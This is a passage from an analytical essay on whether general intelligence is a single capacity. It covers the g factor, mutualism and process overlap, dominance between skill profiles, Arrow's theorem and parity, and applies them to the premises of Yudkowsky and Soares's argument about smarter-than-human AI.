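The last column matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from numbers. If 2,001 skills all correlate at 0.5, every possible split between two people is equally likely, and about one pair in a thousand would divide exactly 2,000 to 1. That practically never happens when the skills are unrelated. At a correlation of 0.3, close to the average that Plomin and Deary give for diverse mental abilities, one person would lead on at least nine-tenths of the skills in only one pair in twenty, so in most pairs each person would still lead on many of the skills.

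### A common cause

The figures in the table depend on how strongly skills correlate, not on why. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory (the capacity to hold things in mind while using them), brain size and the efficiency or plasticity of neurons. On any of these views, a person with more of the proposed quantity does better at everything. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept that such factors play a major role but point out that none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*.

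A single biological measure is unlikely to explain why scores on different tests correlate. Alexander puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.2. If two tests each correlated with brain size at 0.2 and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It would take seven or eight independent causes of that strength to produce a correlation of 0.3. Health, schooling and many small genetic differences might well be enough, but *g* would then be the sum of many separate influences.

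*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a LessWrong post, traces the human general factor largely to a shared architecture, since nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory and language. That can't be the whole explanation, because something everyone has equally doesn't make some people score higher than others. A commenter on the post suggests a better version, in which neurons have much the same design throughout one brain but vary between people, so a slightly better design would improve all of a person's abilities.

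### Overlapping elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests could correlate positively without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same elements.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, all equally important, and one test draws on 250 of them at random and another on 360. On average, the second test will include 36 per cent of the first test's 250 elements, or 90. A test's variance is proportional to the number of elements it draws on, and the covariance of two tests is proportional to the number they share. The correlation is therefore 90/√(250 × 360), or 0.3. In general, if two tests draw on fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the elements, the expected correlation is *p*₁*p*₂/√(*p*₁*p*₂) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

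This has the same form as Spearman's rule, with √*p* in place of each test's loading. The correlations produced by Thomson's elements would therefore pass Spearman's check on four tests, apart from chance variation, and a factor analyst would find a general factor. A high loading would mean only that a test used a large fraction of the elements. McFarland makes a similar point in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, using computer simulations in which several independent abilities affect test performance.

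Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though the theory implies that a narrow test should use few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look nearly identical but correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage can have very specific effects. If every test used elements from all over the brain, a stroke should do a little harm to everything, yet C.N. lost the ability to recognise tunes but kept her speech.

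The objection from brain damage is serious if tests draw their elements at random, but much weaker if tests of music share some elements with one another and not with tests of language. That is roughly the modern form of the idea. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, deny that *g* is a general intelligence. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, write that the tests in a battery draw on overlapping processes of executive attention, which are useful in every domain, as well as processes specific to one domain. Burgoyne (2022) explains that this produces the positive manifold because all tests draw on the same pool of general processes, and the clusters within it because only tests with similar content draw on the same specific ones.

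In a hypothetical example, every test depends equally on eight independent processes. All tests use the same three executive processes, tests of the same type share three more, and each test has two of its own. Two verbal tests then share six of the eight processes and correlate at 0.75, while a verbal and a spatial test share three and correlate at 0.375. Factor analysis would find a verbal factor, a spatial factor and a general factor above them, although the example contains no general ability.

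A defender of *g* could fairly reply that the three executive processes, added together, are a general ability under another name, since every test in this simple example uses them in the same proportions. But two people might have equal totals because one is better at ignoring distractions and the other at keeping more in mind. A test that relied mainly on one of these processes would tell them apart.

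For this reason Kovacs and Conway (2019) interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities and reject the idea that it reflects an underlying general ability. The LessWrong reply to Alexander illustrates such an index with a "football quotient" that adds up scores for dribbling, shooting and the other parts of the game. Two players can have the same quotient but quite different skills.

### Abilities that help one another

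Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities correlate because each helps the others to grow, which they call *mutualism*. They compare abilities to the parts of an ecosystem. If a survey of lakes found that clean water, abundant fish and varied plants went together, a biologist could explain this by the way they support one another, without assuming a hidden "lake factor". In a child, better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good problem-solving strategies, and those strategies use memory more efficiently. Language and reasoning may help each other in the same way.

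Their model gives each ability *i* a level *x*ᵢ that grows according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth, *K*ᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability *j*. The first term describes growth that levels off at *K*ᵢ, and the second adds the help from all the other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so an ability's final level is its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

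The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit *K* independently, with an average of 3, so a high limit for one ability didn't make a high limit for another more likely. When the abilities didn't help each other, their final levels were uncorrelated. When the researchers set the strength of mutual help, *M*, to 0.05 for every pair, the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and factor analysis found a single general factor. In this model, a person with an unusually high limit for memory ends up slightly better at everything else, and another person may get the same overall advantage from language.

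The result holds under a range of assumptions. Some abilities can hinder others, as when years spent on chess leave no time for another specialism. The correlations stay mostly positive as long as help is more common than hindrance. When the researchers made help strong within groups of abilities (0.08) and weak between groups (0.02), they got four group factors with a general factor above them, similar to the hierarchy in real data. Weaker links between the groups would bring the result closer to Gardner's independent intelligences.

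The model is more sensitive to the amount of help. At 0.05, a typical ability settles at 12, the solution of *x* = 3 + 15 × 0.05*x*. At 0.06 it settles at 30, and from about 0.067 upwards it grows without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that unbounded growth is unrealistic and cite work in which a little random noise prevents it. They chose 0.05 arbitrarily. The simulation shows that mutual help could produce the positive manifold, but it doesn't measure how much real abilities help one another.

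### Telling the explanations apart

Correlations from a single round of testing can't show whether the general factor reflects one ability or many. Van der Maas and colleagues note that their model with equal links is statistically equivalent to a model with one general factor and equal loadings, because both imply exactly the same table of correlations. Agreement between batteries can't show this either. In Thomson's model, tests from different batteries draw on the same pool of elements, so their general factors would also correlate almost perfectly. Johnson and colleagues took their result as strong evidence for a common component of intelligence, which it is if "component" can mean a pool of separate elements.

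Shared genetic influences, like those Mosing and colleagues found for music and reasoning, also fit every account. The genes could affect one common cause, an element that several tests use, or a single ability that then helps the others grow.

Infant test scores are more informative. In 1949 Nancy Bayley reported that scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18, though the correlation became high later in childhood. The mutualism model predicts this pattern, because early scores depend mainly on each ability's starting level and growth rate, and final scores depend on neither. Someone who believes in a common cause can answer that tests for babies and adults measure different things, which is surely true to some extent.

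Tracking what happens to other abilities when one changes would provide better evidence. If abilities help one another, a child who gets ahead of her usual level in one should later gain in another. Ren and colleagues tested 160 primary-school children in China three times on fluid intelligence and on associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information. They used a statistical model to separate each child's stable level from temporary departures and estimate whether a departure in one ability predicted a later departure in the other. They reported in 2026 that it did, and concluded that the two abilities reinforce each other.

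Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) disagreed that August in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They didn't have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough because the estimates depend only on the correlations. In the same kind of model, associative learning predicted later fluid intelligence with a standardised effect of 0.29. The effect in the other direction was 0.13, which could easily be chance. They then ran the model backwards in time, which should reverse the sign of a genuine effect, but both effects stayed positive. When they modelled the change between one test and the next, they found no effect in either direction. A model with no influence between the two abilities fitted the data very well.

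So the Chinese study neither establishes nor refutes mutualism. It tested 160 children on two abilities, and could easily have missed many small influences among sixteen abilities. Sorjonen had earlier made a similar objection to a 2017 study of vocabulary and reasoning in adolescents and young adults, so mutualism has less support from real development than its simulations might suggest.

The newest evidence fits poorly with simple versions of every account. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) compares the differences between children with the changes within each child, using four studies in Greek-speaking schools. In one study, which tested children in three successive years, the relations between abilities were highly stable, but the children who changed across a broad range of abilities in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second.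 In another, children aged 5 to 7 did 30 sessions of attention training, and their abilities were much more weakly correlated within each child over time than across children. Across the studies, *g* was strong at each age but was only very weakly related to how a child's abilities then developed.

If *g* were a single quantity that raised every ability as it grew in each child, the changes should have been more uniform. Mutualism has a similar problem if abilities help one another to the same degree in every child. Measurement error may explain some of the discrepancy, because a change score contains the errors of two tests, and the reliability of the changes varied substantially in the largest study. Still, a correlation between people's abilities at one age is poor evidence of how those abilities developed in any one person.

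The most direct test would be to train one group of children in a single ability and compare them with a group trained in something else. If abilities overlap because of a single common cause, the benefit should stay with the trained ability, unless the training happens to change the cause itself. Process overlap predicts gains on every test that uses the trained process. Mutualism predicts that gains gradually spread to other abilities, at least while the children are still developing.

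### Is the general factor an artefact?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for the cause of *g* at all. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in his 2007 essay *g, a Statistical Myth*, as quoted in the blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, written in reply, that a general factor must appear whenever tests all correlate positively, so finding one is no more of a discovery than noticing that no number in a collection of large squares is prime.

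Shalizi is right about the mathematics: if every correlation in a table is positive, the first principal component always gives every test a positive weight. But that component can explain little more of the variance than it would if the tests were unrelated. If four tests all correlate at 0.01, it accounts for 25.75 per cent of the variance, compared with 25 per cent for completely unrelated tests. Researchers had to discover empirically that mental tests correlate positively and substantially, because no theorem guarantees it.

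Shalizi also charges that psychologists built the correlations into their tests. He suspects that by now nobody would accept a new intelligence test that did not correlate well with the old ones. This must be true of some tests, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Spearman found the pattern in school subjects before there was a standard intelligence test. Thurstone was looking for separate abilities and still found correlated ones, and Visser found the pattern in tests of the intelligences that Gardner considers independent.

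Tests made for other purposes fit the pattern too. *Scholastic Assessment or g?* (2004) found a correlation of 0.82 between the SAT scores of 917 people and a general factor from the American armed forces' vocational aptitude tests. Shalizi could fairly answer that both consist largely of skills taught in school. The selection of tests is a bigger problem for claims about how broad *g* is. Batteries without music, drawing or originality can establish that *g* is common to the tests they contain, but not how far it extends beyond them.

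Gould's objection succeeds against one inference, from a general factor in the data to a general capacity in the head. The 1,000 simulated people in the mutualism study have no such capacity, yet factor analysis still finds the factor. Krakauer calls the statistical regularity *psychometric g* and its supposed single cause *psychological g*. In Thomson's theory, process overlap and mutualism, some form of the regularity exists without that cause.

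The general factor, *g*, is useful even if no single cause produces it. Krakauer describes it as a strong predictor of job performance, educational attainment and health. It may be like a price index, which is a good guide to the cost of living although no single force moves all prices.

### How much overlap the argument needs

Premise 2 is only that skills overlap, so it depends on the correlations and not on any explanation for them. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, the same person is better at both in two-thirds of pairs of people. This holds whether the correlation comes from better neurons, shared executive processes or abilities that helped each other develop in childhood. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need to assume a single general capacity, and a critic who showed that none exists would not refute the premise.

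The phrase "substantial overlap" is accurate for the abilities that intelligence tests measure, but it overstates the overlap for a good musical ear. Nobody has good figures for composing or novel-writing. In any case, we couldn't rank the composer and his sister by a single capacity, because about half of the variation in ability lies outside *g*, and two people with the same *g* can have very different talents.

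## When one mind can be called more capable than another

If we can't rank the composer and his sister by any single capacity, perhaps we can't rank any two minds. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He compares minds to symphonies, which vary in pitch, melody and tempo as well as in loudness. He also says no scientific evidence supports ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. According to him, a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though people outdo squirrels at many other things.

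Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a counterexample from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at each of these, and so is better at playing centre field, no matter how the skills are weighted.

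One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every skill and higher on at least one, as the centre fielder's is compared with the blogger's. Dominance requires only that we can tell who is ahead on each skill, so we can use it to compare profiles without an overall scale. A reader commented under the post that people know which skills centre field takes but understand the components of intelligence much less well. Dominance between two minds would therefore be hard to verify, but it would still be a meaningful comparison.

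Kelly also makes a more modest claim, that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything. He expects minds to face the same trade-offs as other engineered things. His prediction may well come true, but it makes sense only if we understand what it would be for a machine to do everything better than people, and doing everything better is one clear meaning of "smarter than humans".

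### Davis and the single scale

Three years before Kelly, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) made a more careful objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that AI of human-level intelligence would soon lead to AI of vastly greater intelligence, and he writes differential equations that treat intelligence as one quantity that grows over time. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thinks the argument depends on it rather strongly. Without a single scale, Davis says, there is much less reason to expect quick progress from human to superhuman intelligence.

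The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, responded in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply points out that Bostrom offered the equations only as illustrations, and that he said a mind could instead be represented by a profile of many abilities. It also quotes a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. In his version, if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build even better programmers. If programming ability also correlates with other reasoning abilities, those will rise as well.

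Chalmers's version shows that the forecast doesn't need a single scale, but this version depends heavily on its second "if". If intelligence were a single scale, a system that got better at programming would automatically get better at strategy and physics. If the abilities are separate, someone has to show that progress in programming also improves the others, and MIRI lists this among the core questions for Bostrom's view. Davis's objection is therefore still a reason to ask for evidence that abilities overlap in machines, but it doesn't count against comparing minds. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cites Davis's paper but maintains that there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees.

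### How rare dominance is

Dominance refutes Kelly's inference, but it ranks few pairs of people. Take two people at random and a list of *k* skills. If the skills are unrelated, each person has an even chance of being better at any one of them, so the probability that the same person is better at all *k* is 2 × (½)ᵏ, or 2¹⁻ᵏ.

Correlation between skills considerably raises the chance that one person leads another on all of them. Suppose that scores on *k* skills follow bell curves and that every pair of skills correlates at 0.5. One person's lead on skill *i* then behaves like *S* + *E*ᵢ, where *S* is the same for every skill, *E*ᵢ is specific to skill *i*, and all these numbers are independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero. The person leads on every skill when −*S* is smaller than every *E*ᵢ. Because −*S* follows the same curve as the *E*ᵢ, each of these *k* + 1 numbers is equally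 likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(*k* + 1). Either person could be the one who leads, so the chance of dominance is 2/(*k* + 1).

If two people are compared on ten skills, the chance that one is better at all ten is 0.2 per cent if the skills are unrelated and 18 per cent if they correlate at 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, which is closer to the average for diverse mental abilities, the chance is about 7 per cent. It falls as more skills are compared. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 2 per cent for a hundred skills and 0.1 per cent for 2,001.

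A single exception defeats dominance, even if the skill is trivial. The sister who is better at two thousand things does not dominate her brother, because he is the better composer. If Kelly is right about the acorns, no human dominates a squirrel. Anyone who thinks these two comparisons have obvious answers is relying on a weaker standard than dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a weaker standard in premise 4.

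If we weaken the standard so that a mind can rank higher despite being worse at one skill in ten, the proportion of pairs we can rank doubles from 18 to 36 per cent when the skills have a correlation of 0.5, and rises from 0.2 to about 2 per cent when they are unrelated. But we then need a reason to ignore the skill at which the higher-ranked mind is worse.

### What "cleverer" means

Philosophers of language have studied this problem because many ordinary adjectives have several dimensions. A person can be healthy in the heart and unhealthy in the joints, and a country can have fair elections but poor protection of basic liberties. Hans Kamp used "clever" as an example in his 1975 paper *Two theories about adjectives*. In the older of the two theories, the meaning of "clever" is a function that turns the meaning of "man" into that of "clever man", and does the same for "poodle". On this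 view, a clever poodle need not be clever by the standards we apply to people, so "clever" doesn't pick out one fixed level of anything.

Kamp's paper also gives an influential account of comparatives, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) explain and criticise in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. "Clever" is vague, so there is more than one acceptable way to draw the line between people who are clever and people who are not. On this account, one person is at least as clever as another if every acceptable way of drawing the line that counts the second as clever also counts the first as clever.

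This always gives an answer for an adjective with one dimension, such as "tall", because any line that counts the shorter of two people as tall also counts the taller. "Clever" is different, because the acceptable lines also differ in how much weight they give each skill. A line that gives most weight to music may count the composer as clever but not his sister, while one that gives more weight to writing may do the reverse. On Kamp's account, neither is then at least as clever as the other.

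The same account can yield the verdict in premise 4. Suppose the sister leads on two thousand skills and the composer on one, all by the same amount. In a weighted total, he comes out ahead only if music counts for more than all the other skills combined. Hardly anyone would accept that as a way of using "clever". If we rule it out, every remaining standard that counts him as clever also counts her as clever, so she is cleverer. That gives us a principled reason to ignore his lead in music, since no reasonable standard makes it decisive. We still have to say which standards are reasonable, but most people who disagree about how to weigh music against fiction could agree to rule out one that lopsided.

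D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that Kamp's theory doesn't allow comparatives to be vague. Their example is about health, but it works equally well for the siblings. Imagine a long row of sisters who are all equally poor at music. The first can barely write a letter, each writes slightly better than the one before, and the last is a great novelist. The first is clearly not as clever as the composer, and we can suppose that the last clearly is. Yet it seems absurd that one sister should be the first to match him just because she writes very slightly better than the sister before her. Blurred boundaries like this are a standard sign of vagueness.

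D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that a conversation usually leaves open several rules for combining skills into an overall ranking. A comparison is definitely true if it holds under every rule left open, definitely false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. "The sister is smarter than the composer" is unsettled when each leads on one skill, and definitely true when she leads on two thousand. On the cases that matter for premises 3 and 4, this gives much the same results as Kamp's account. But for the original siblings, Kamp's account makes "at least as clever" definitely false in both directions, while D'Ambrosio and Hedden can hold that it must be true in at least one direction, though it may be indeterminate which.

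### Incomparable, or on a par

Two agents are *incomparable* when neither is more capable overall and they are not exactly equal either. It is tempting to think that siblings whom nobody can rank must simply be equal. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out. *Parity of Value* (2007), a philosophy blog post, sets it out for the creative genius of Mozart and Michelangelo, an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For the siblings it runs:

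1. The composer is neither smarter nor less smart than his sister.
2. With a slightly better ear, and everything else unchanged, he would be smarter than he is now.
3. Even then, he would not be smarter than his sister.

If the siblings were equal, any improvement in the composer would put him ahead. According to step 3, a small improvement doesn't put him ahead, so they are not equal. Together with step 1, this means that none of the three usual relations holds between them. Step 2 is hard to dispute because the improved composer dominates the actual one. If his profile is 9 for music and 4 for novels, the improvement only raises the 9 to 9.1.

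*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) describes three common reactions to hard comparisons like this one. Some philosophers think that one sibling is smarter or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Others think the two can't be compared. A third group thinks the matter is indeterminate because "smarter" is vague. The first and third groups can both resist the small-improvement argument. On the first view, our reluctance to rank the siblings shows only our ignorance, so steps 1 and 3 might be false. On the third, the two steps may be neither true nor false, in which case they can't establish the argument's conclusion.

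Chang proposes a fourth answer. She thinks two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, and she calls such things *on a par*. Her *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes parity as a positive relation that doesn't reduce to the other three. A positive relation, such as "at least as good as", describes how two things are related, while a negative one, such as "not worse than", describes only how they are not. In her usage, "incomparable" covers only pairs with no positive relation between them, so siblings who are on a par don't count as incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* follows her usage but notes that philosophers have reached no consensus on these words.

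To show that some hard cases are comparable, Chang imagines a dreadful composer who also writes poor novels. The sister is plainly smarter than he is, so the two are comparable. His music then improves in tiny steps, with nothing else changing, until he is as good as the real composer. Chang's principle is that a tiny change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If that is right, the sister is comparable with him at every step, including the last, so the siblings are comparable too. Since the small-improvement argument has ruled out "smarter", "less smart" and "equal", they must be on a par.

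*Parity and Comparability*, a paper on this chaining argument, objects that Chang's principle begs the question. Someone who believes in incomparability already thinks that comparability fails somewhere along the chain, and the argument gives them no independent reason to think otherwise. The chain also closely resembles the row of sisters. Paradoxes about vagueness typically proceed by small steps that each seem harmless. Chang acknowledges this, but argues at length that her cases are different. Vagueness seems the simpler explanation, because we have to accept that "smarter" has blurred boundaries whether or not there is a fourth relation.

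Chang believes that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable, so parity would allow many hard choices to be justified. But this dispute hardly matters for premise 3, because nobody can truthfully say that one sibling is smarter, whether the two are on a par, strictly incomparable or a borderline case. Only the view that a hidden fact settles which sibling is smarter contradicts premise 3. Its defenders would still have to explain what sort of fact that could be, since we may already know everything about how well each sibling composes and writes.

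Chang also holds that things can be compared only in some respect. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo in creativity, for example, but not simply better. Premise 5 meets this requirement because it is only about practically important skills.

### Arrow's theorem

A result from the theory of voting seems at first to support Kelly. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning several people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D’Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to adjectives with several dimensions. Each skill plays the part of a voter, and its "ballot" ranks the agents from best to worst at that skill. In these terms, the conditions on a rule for ranking agents overall are:

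- The rule uses only the order of the agents on each skill. It ignores the size of any lead and doesn't compare a lead on one skill with a lead on another.
- It puts all the agents in order, possibly with ties, and leaves no gaps or circles.
- It works for every combination of profiles the agents could have.
- If one agent leads another on every skill, it ranks the first agent higher.
- Its ranking of two agents depends only on their own levels, whatever the levels of anyone else.
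- No single skill settles every comparison by itself.

If there are at least three agents and a finite number of skills, no rule satisfies all six conditions.

The condition about other agents is the least obvious. Suppose we rank two people, Ada and Ben, by adding up their places on three skills, with the lowest total winning. Ada comes first on two skills and second on the third, for a total of 4, and Ben has 5. Then two newcomers join. They finish below both Ada and Ben on the first two skills but between them on the third, where Ada drops to fourth place. Her total is now 6 and Ben's is still 5, so Ben ranks above Ada even though neither one's abilities have changed.

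If all six conditions applied to "smarter", we could say that one agent is better than another at something, but never that one is smarter overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most such adjectives, since people use them without trouble. Ordinary use isn't conclusive, because people can talk fluently about things that make no sense. But several of the conditions are open to doubt, and if any one of them is dropped, at least one rule for ranking agents overall satisfies the rest.

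Excluding combinations of skills that never occur doesn't help much to avoid the impossibility result. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that the meaning of "intelligent" need not cover someone with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, because such people are so unlikely. But Kim Peek and other savants show that some very uneven profiles exist, and theorists have found that the impossibility holds even under various weaker assumptions about which combinations the rule must handle.

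Another option is to accept gaps in the ranking. We could then call one agent smarter only if it dominates the other, but the figures for ten skills show that this leaves most pairs of people unranked. If we accept circles instead, we can use majority rule and call the agent who leads on more skills smarter.

The remaining way out is to use the size of the leads. *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Arrow excluded such information because he thought nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to make up for somebody else's opposite preference. With skills, we often have some idea of how far ahead one person is, but we still have to weigh a lead in music against a lead in novels, which is the siblings' problem again. Many different sets of weights may seem reasonable, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this is why comparatives like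 "smarter" are often vague. So Arrow's theorem shows that a bare list of who leads on what can't always produce a satisfactory ranking of three or more agents, but it doesn't make the word "smarter" meaningless.

### Majorities that run in a circle

The two-thousand-to-one example most naturally suggests the standard "better at more skills". According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, the linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed a related rule for the word "intelligent". On her account, a person is intelligent if they reach a certain threshold on enough dimensions, and one person is at least as intelligent as another if they reach it on at least as many. This can't be quite right, because two pupils might pass the same ten exams, one with top marks and the other with bare passes, and Sassoon's rule would make them equally intelligent even though one did better in every exam.

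Majority rule avoids this problem because it compares the two people directly on each skill. But it gives every skill the same importance, an assumption that D'Ambrosio and Hedden think suits elections rather than comparisons of ability. Fairness is a good reason to count each voter equally, but it doesn't apply to skills, and reasoning may matter more than parallel parking.

Majorities can also run in a circle. Here are three people with levels from 1 to 10 on three skills:

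| | Music | Novels | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| David | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Elena | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Clara is better than David at music and novels, David is better than Elena at music and mathematics, and Elena is better than Clara at novels and mathematics. If being better at more of these three skills made someone smarter, Clara would be smarter than David, David smarter than Elena, and Elena smarter than Clara. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. A few philosophers accept that "better than" can form such a cycle, but most think no comparative can. A ranking with no top or bottom is also not much use for finding out who is smartest.

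When skills are unrelated, it is not especially rare for three people to form a circle in which A beats B on most skills, B beats C, and C beats A. With three skills, there are six possible orders of the people on each skill, giving 216 combinations. Twelve of these, or one in 18, produce a circle. With 2,001 unrelated skills, the proportion is nearly 9 per cent.

Majority rule works much better when skills overlap. If the 2,001 skills all correlate at 0.5, each person's level on a skill can be split into a part common to every skill and a part specific to that one, whatever the cause of the correlation. Over so many skills the specific parts largely cancel out, so the person with the higher common part will almost always lead on most skills. Ranking people by a single number, such as the common part, can't produce a circle, so circles can arise only among people whose common parts are nearly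 equal. Here premise 2 directly supports comparing people by how many skills they lead on.

### Lopsided leads

Even without any overlap, the circles don't undermine premise 4, because its margins are very large, whereas Clara, David and Elena each win by only two skills to one.

Suppose several agents form a circle in which each leads the next in most skills, and the last leads the first. In any one skill, at least one agent doesn't lead the next, because otherwise every agent would be better at that skill than itself. In the table, Elena doesn't lead Clara in music, David doesn't lead Elena in novels, and Clara doesn't lead David in mathematics.

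Now suppose there are 2,001 skills with no ties, and each agent in a circle trails the next on at most one of them. On every skill, at least one agent must trail the next, because they can't each lead the next all the way around. The circle therefore needs at least 2,001 agents. In general, if each agent trails the next on at most *t* of *n* skills, a circle needs at least *n*/*t* agents. Three agents can't form one if each leads the next on more than two-thirds of the skills. If each leads on at least nine-tenths, a circle needs at least ten agents.

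Such giant circles can exist. Imagine 2,001 agents in a ring, each with a different level from 1 to 2,001 on each of 2,001 skills. Each agent's levels are one lower than the previous agent's, except that a 1 becomes 2,001. Every agent then leads the next on 2,000 skills and trails on one, all the way round. The table shows the same construction with three agents. But a giant circle requires a very contrived population, and nothing like it undermines a comparison between two agents or among a handful.

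A lead on nearly all skills also shrinks by a limited amount at each step in a chain of comparisons. If one agent leads a second on all but one skill, and the second leads a third on all but one, then the first leads the third on all but two at most. With 2,001 skills, the first agent would still lead on a majority after a thousand such steps. If the standard is a lead on nine-tenths of skills, the guarantee weakens faster. The first agent is certain to lead the third on only eight-tenths, which is below the standard, and after five steps even a majority isn't certain.

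Premise 4 still has a weakness because a count of leads ignores their size. If the composer is Beethoven and his sister is only very slightly better than he is at each of two thousand other things, the count is still two thousand to one in her favour, but it is no longer silly to hesitate before calling her more capable.

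## Adding abilities into one score

Adding up ability levels, instead of counting leads, makes large leads count for more. *Composite Scores*, a chapter of a psychometrics textbook, defines a composite as a sum of two or more variables, possibly weighted. According to the chapter, clinicians use composite scores whenever they can because a total tends to be more reliable than a single score. The gain is larger when the tests correlate. If two unrelated tests each have a reliability of 0.8, their sum also has a reliability of 0.8. If they correlate at 0.5, the sum has a reliability of 0.87, because the real differences between people then add up faster than the errors do.

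A total can be reliable without measuring anything. Adding a person's shoe size to their house number, for example, gives the same answer every time. For intelligence to be literally a sum, scores on different skills would need comparable units, each skill would need a correct weight, and more of one skill would have to make up for less of another.

### Units

Suppose that in an hour Fiona can read 40 pages or learn 20 lines of verse, while George can read 30 pages or learn 28 lines. Adding the numbers gives Fiona 60 and George 58. If we count the verse in words instead, at eight words to a line, Fiona gets 40 + 160 = 200 and George gets 30 + 224 = 254. George is now ahead only because we changed the unit, and lines are no more correct a unit than words.

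George reads 10 pages fewer than Fiona and learns 8 lines more, so he should come out ahead if a line is worth more than 1¼ pages. A line counts as one page in the first total and as eight pages in the second. People who choose units and then add the scores can therefore choose weights without noticing.

The type of scale determines how far we may change the numbers. A *ratio scale*, such as length, has a real zero but an arbitrary unit, so we may multiply every score by the same positive number. A stick that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. An *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, so we may also add a constant to every score. A day at 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as a day at 10, since those temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, but we can still compare the sizes of two differences. An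 *ordinal scale* gives only an order. If judges rank three novels, we may replace the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 100, because the order stays the same.

Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, point out that the dimensions of one concept may have different types of scale. Intelligence is probably an example. Reading speed is on a ratio scale. Chess ratings are on something like an interval scale, because a gap of 200 points predicts the same results between beginners as between masters, but the zero point is arbitrary. The quality of novels may be only ordinal. To put these skills on the same type of scale, one could treat them all as ordinal, which discards information, or give each novel a point for every novel it beats, which adds information that the ranking doesn't contain. Hedden and Nebel think the first method is wasteful and the second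 arbitrary.

They also discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to rule out any good method. Divide the skills into two or more groups, with no way of comparing scores in one group with scores in another. Then look for a rule that ranks all agents overall, whatever their scores, and meets these conditions:

- It uses nothing except the scores of the agents it is comparing.
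- An agent who leads on every skill ranks higher.
- A tiny change in scores can't overturn a clear verdict.
- The ranking stays the same if someone rescales the scores in any group in a way its scale type allows.

Khmelnitskaya proved that any such rule must depend on one group alone and ignore the others, even for breaking ties. If no two skills are comparable, the rule depends on a single skill. Arrow's theorem left open rules that use how far one mind leads another on a skill, but Khmelnitskaya's result applies even when some of the scales record this.

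One way to avoid the problem is to drop the condition about tiny changes. We could then rank people by chess skill and use their other skills only to break ties. But the slightest edge in chess would outweigh any advantage in everything else, which Hedden and Nebel rightly consider too extreme for most concepts.

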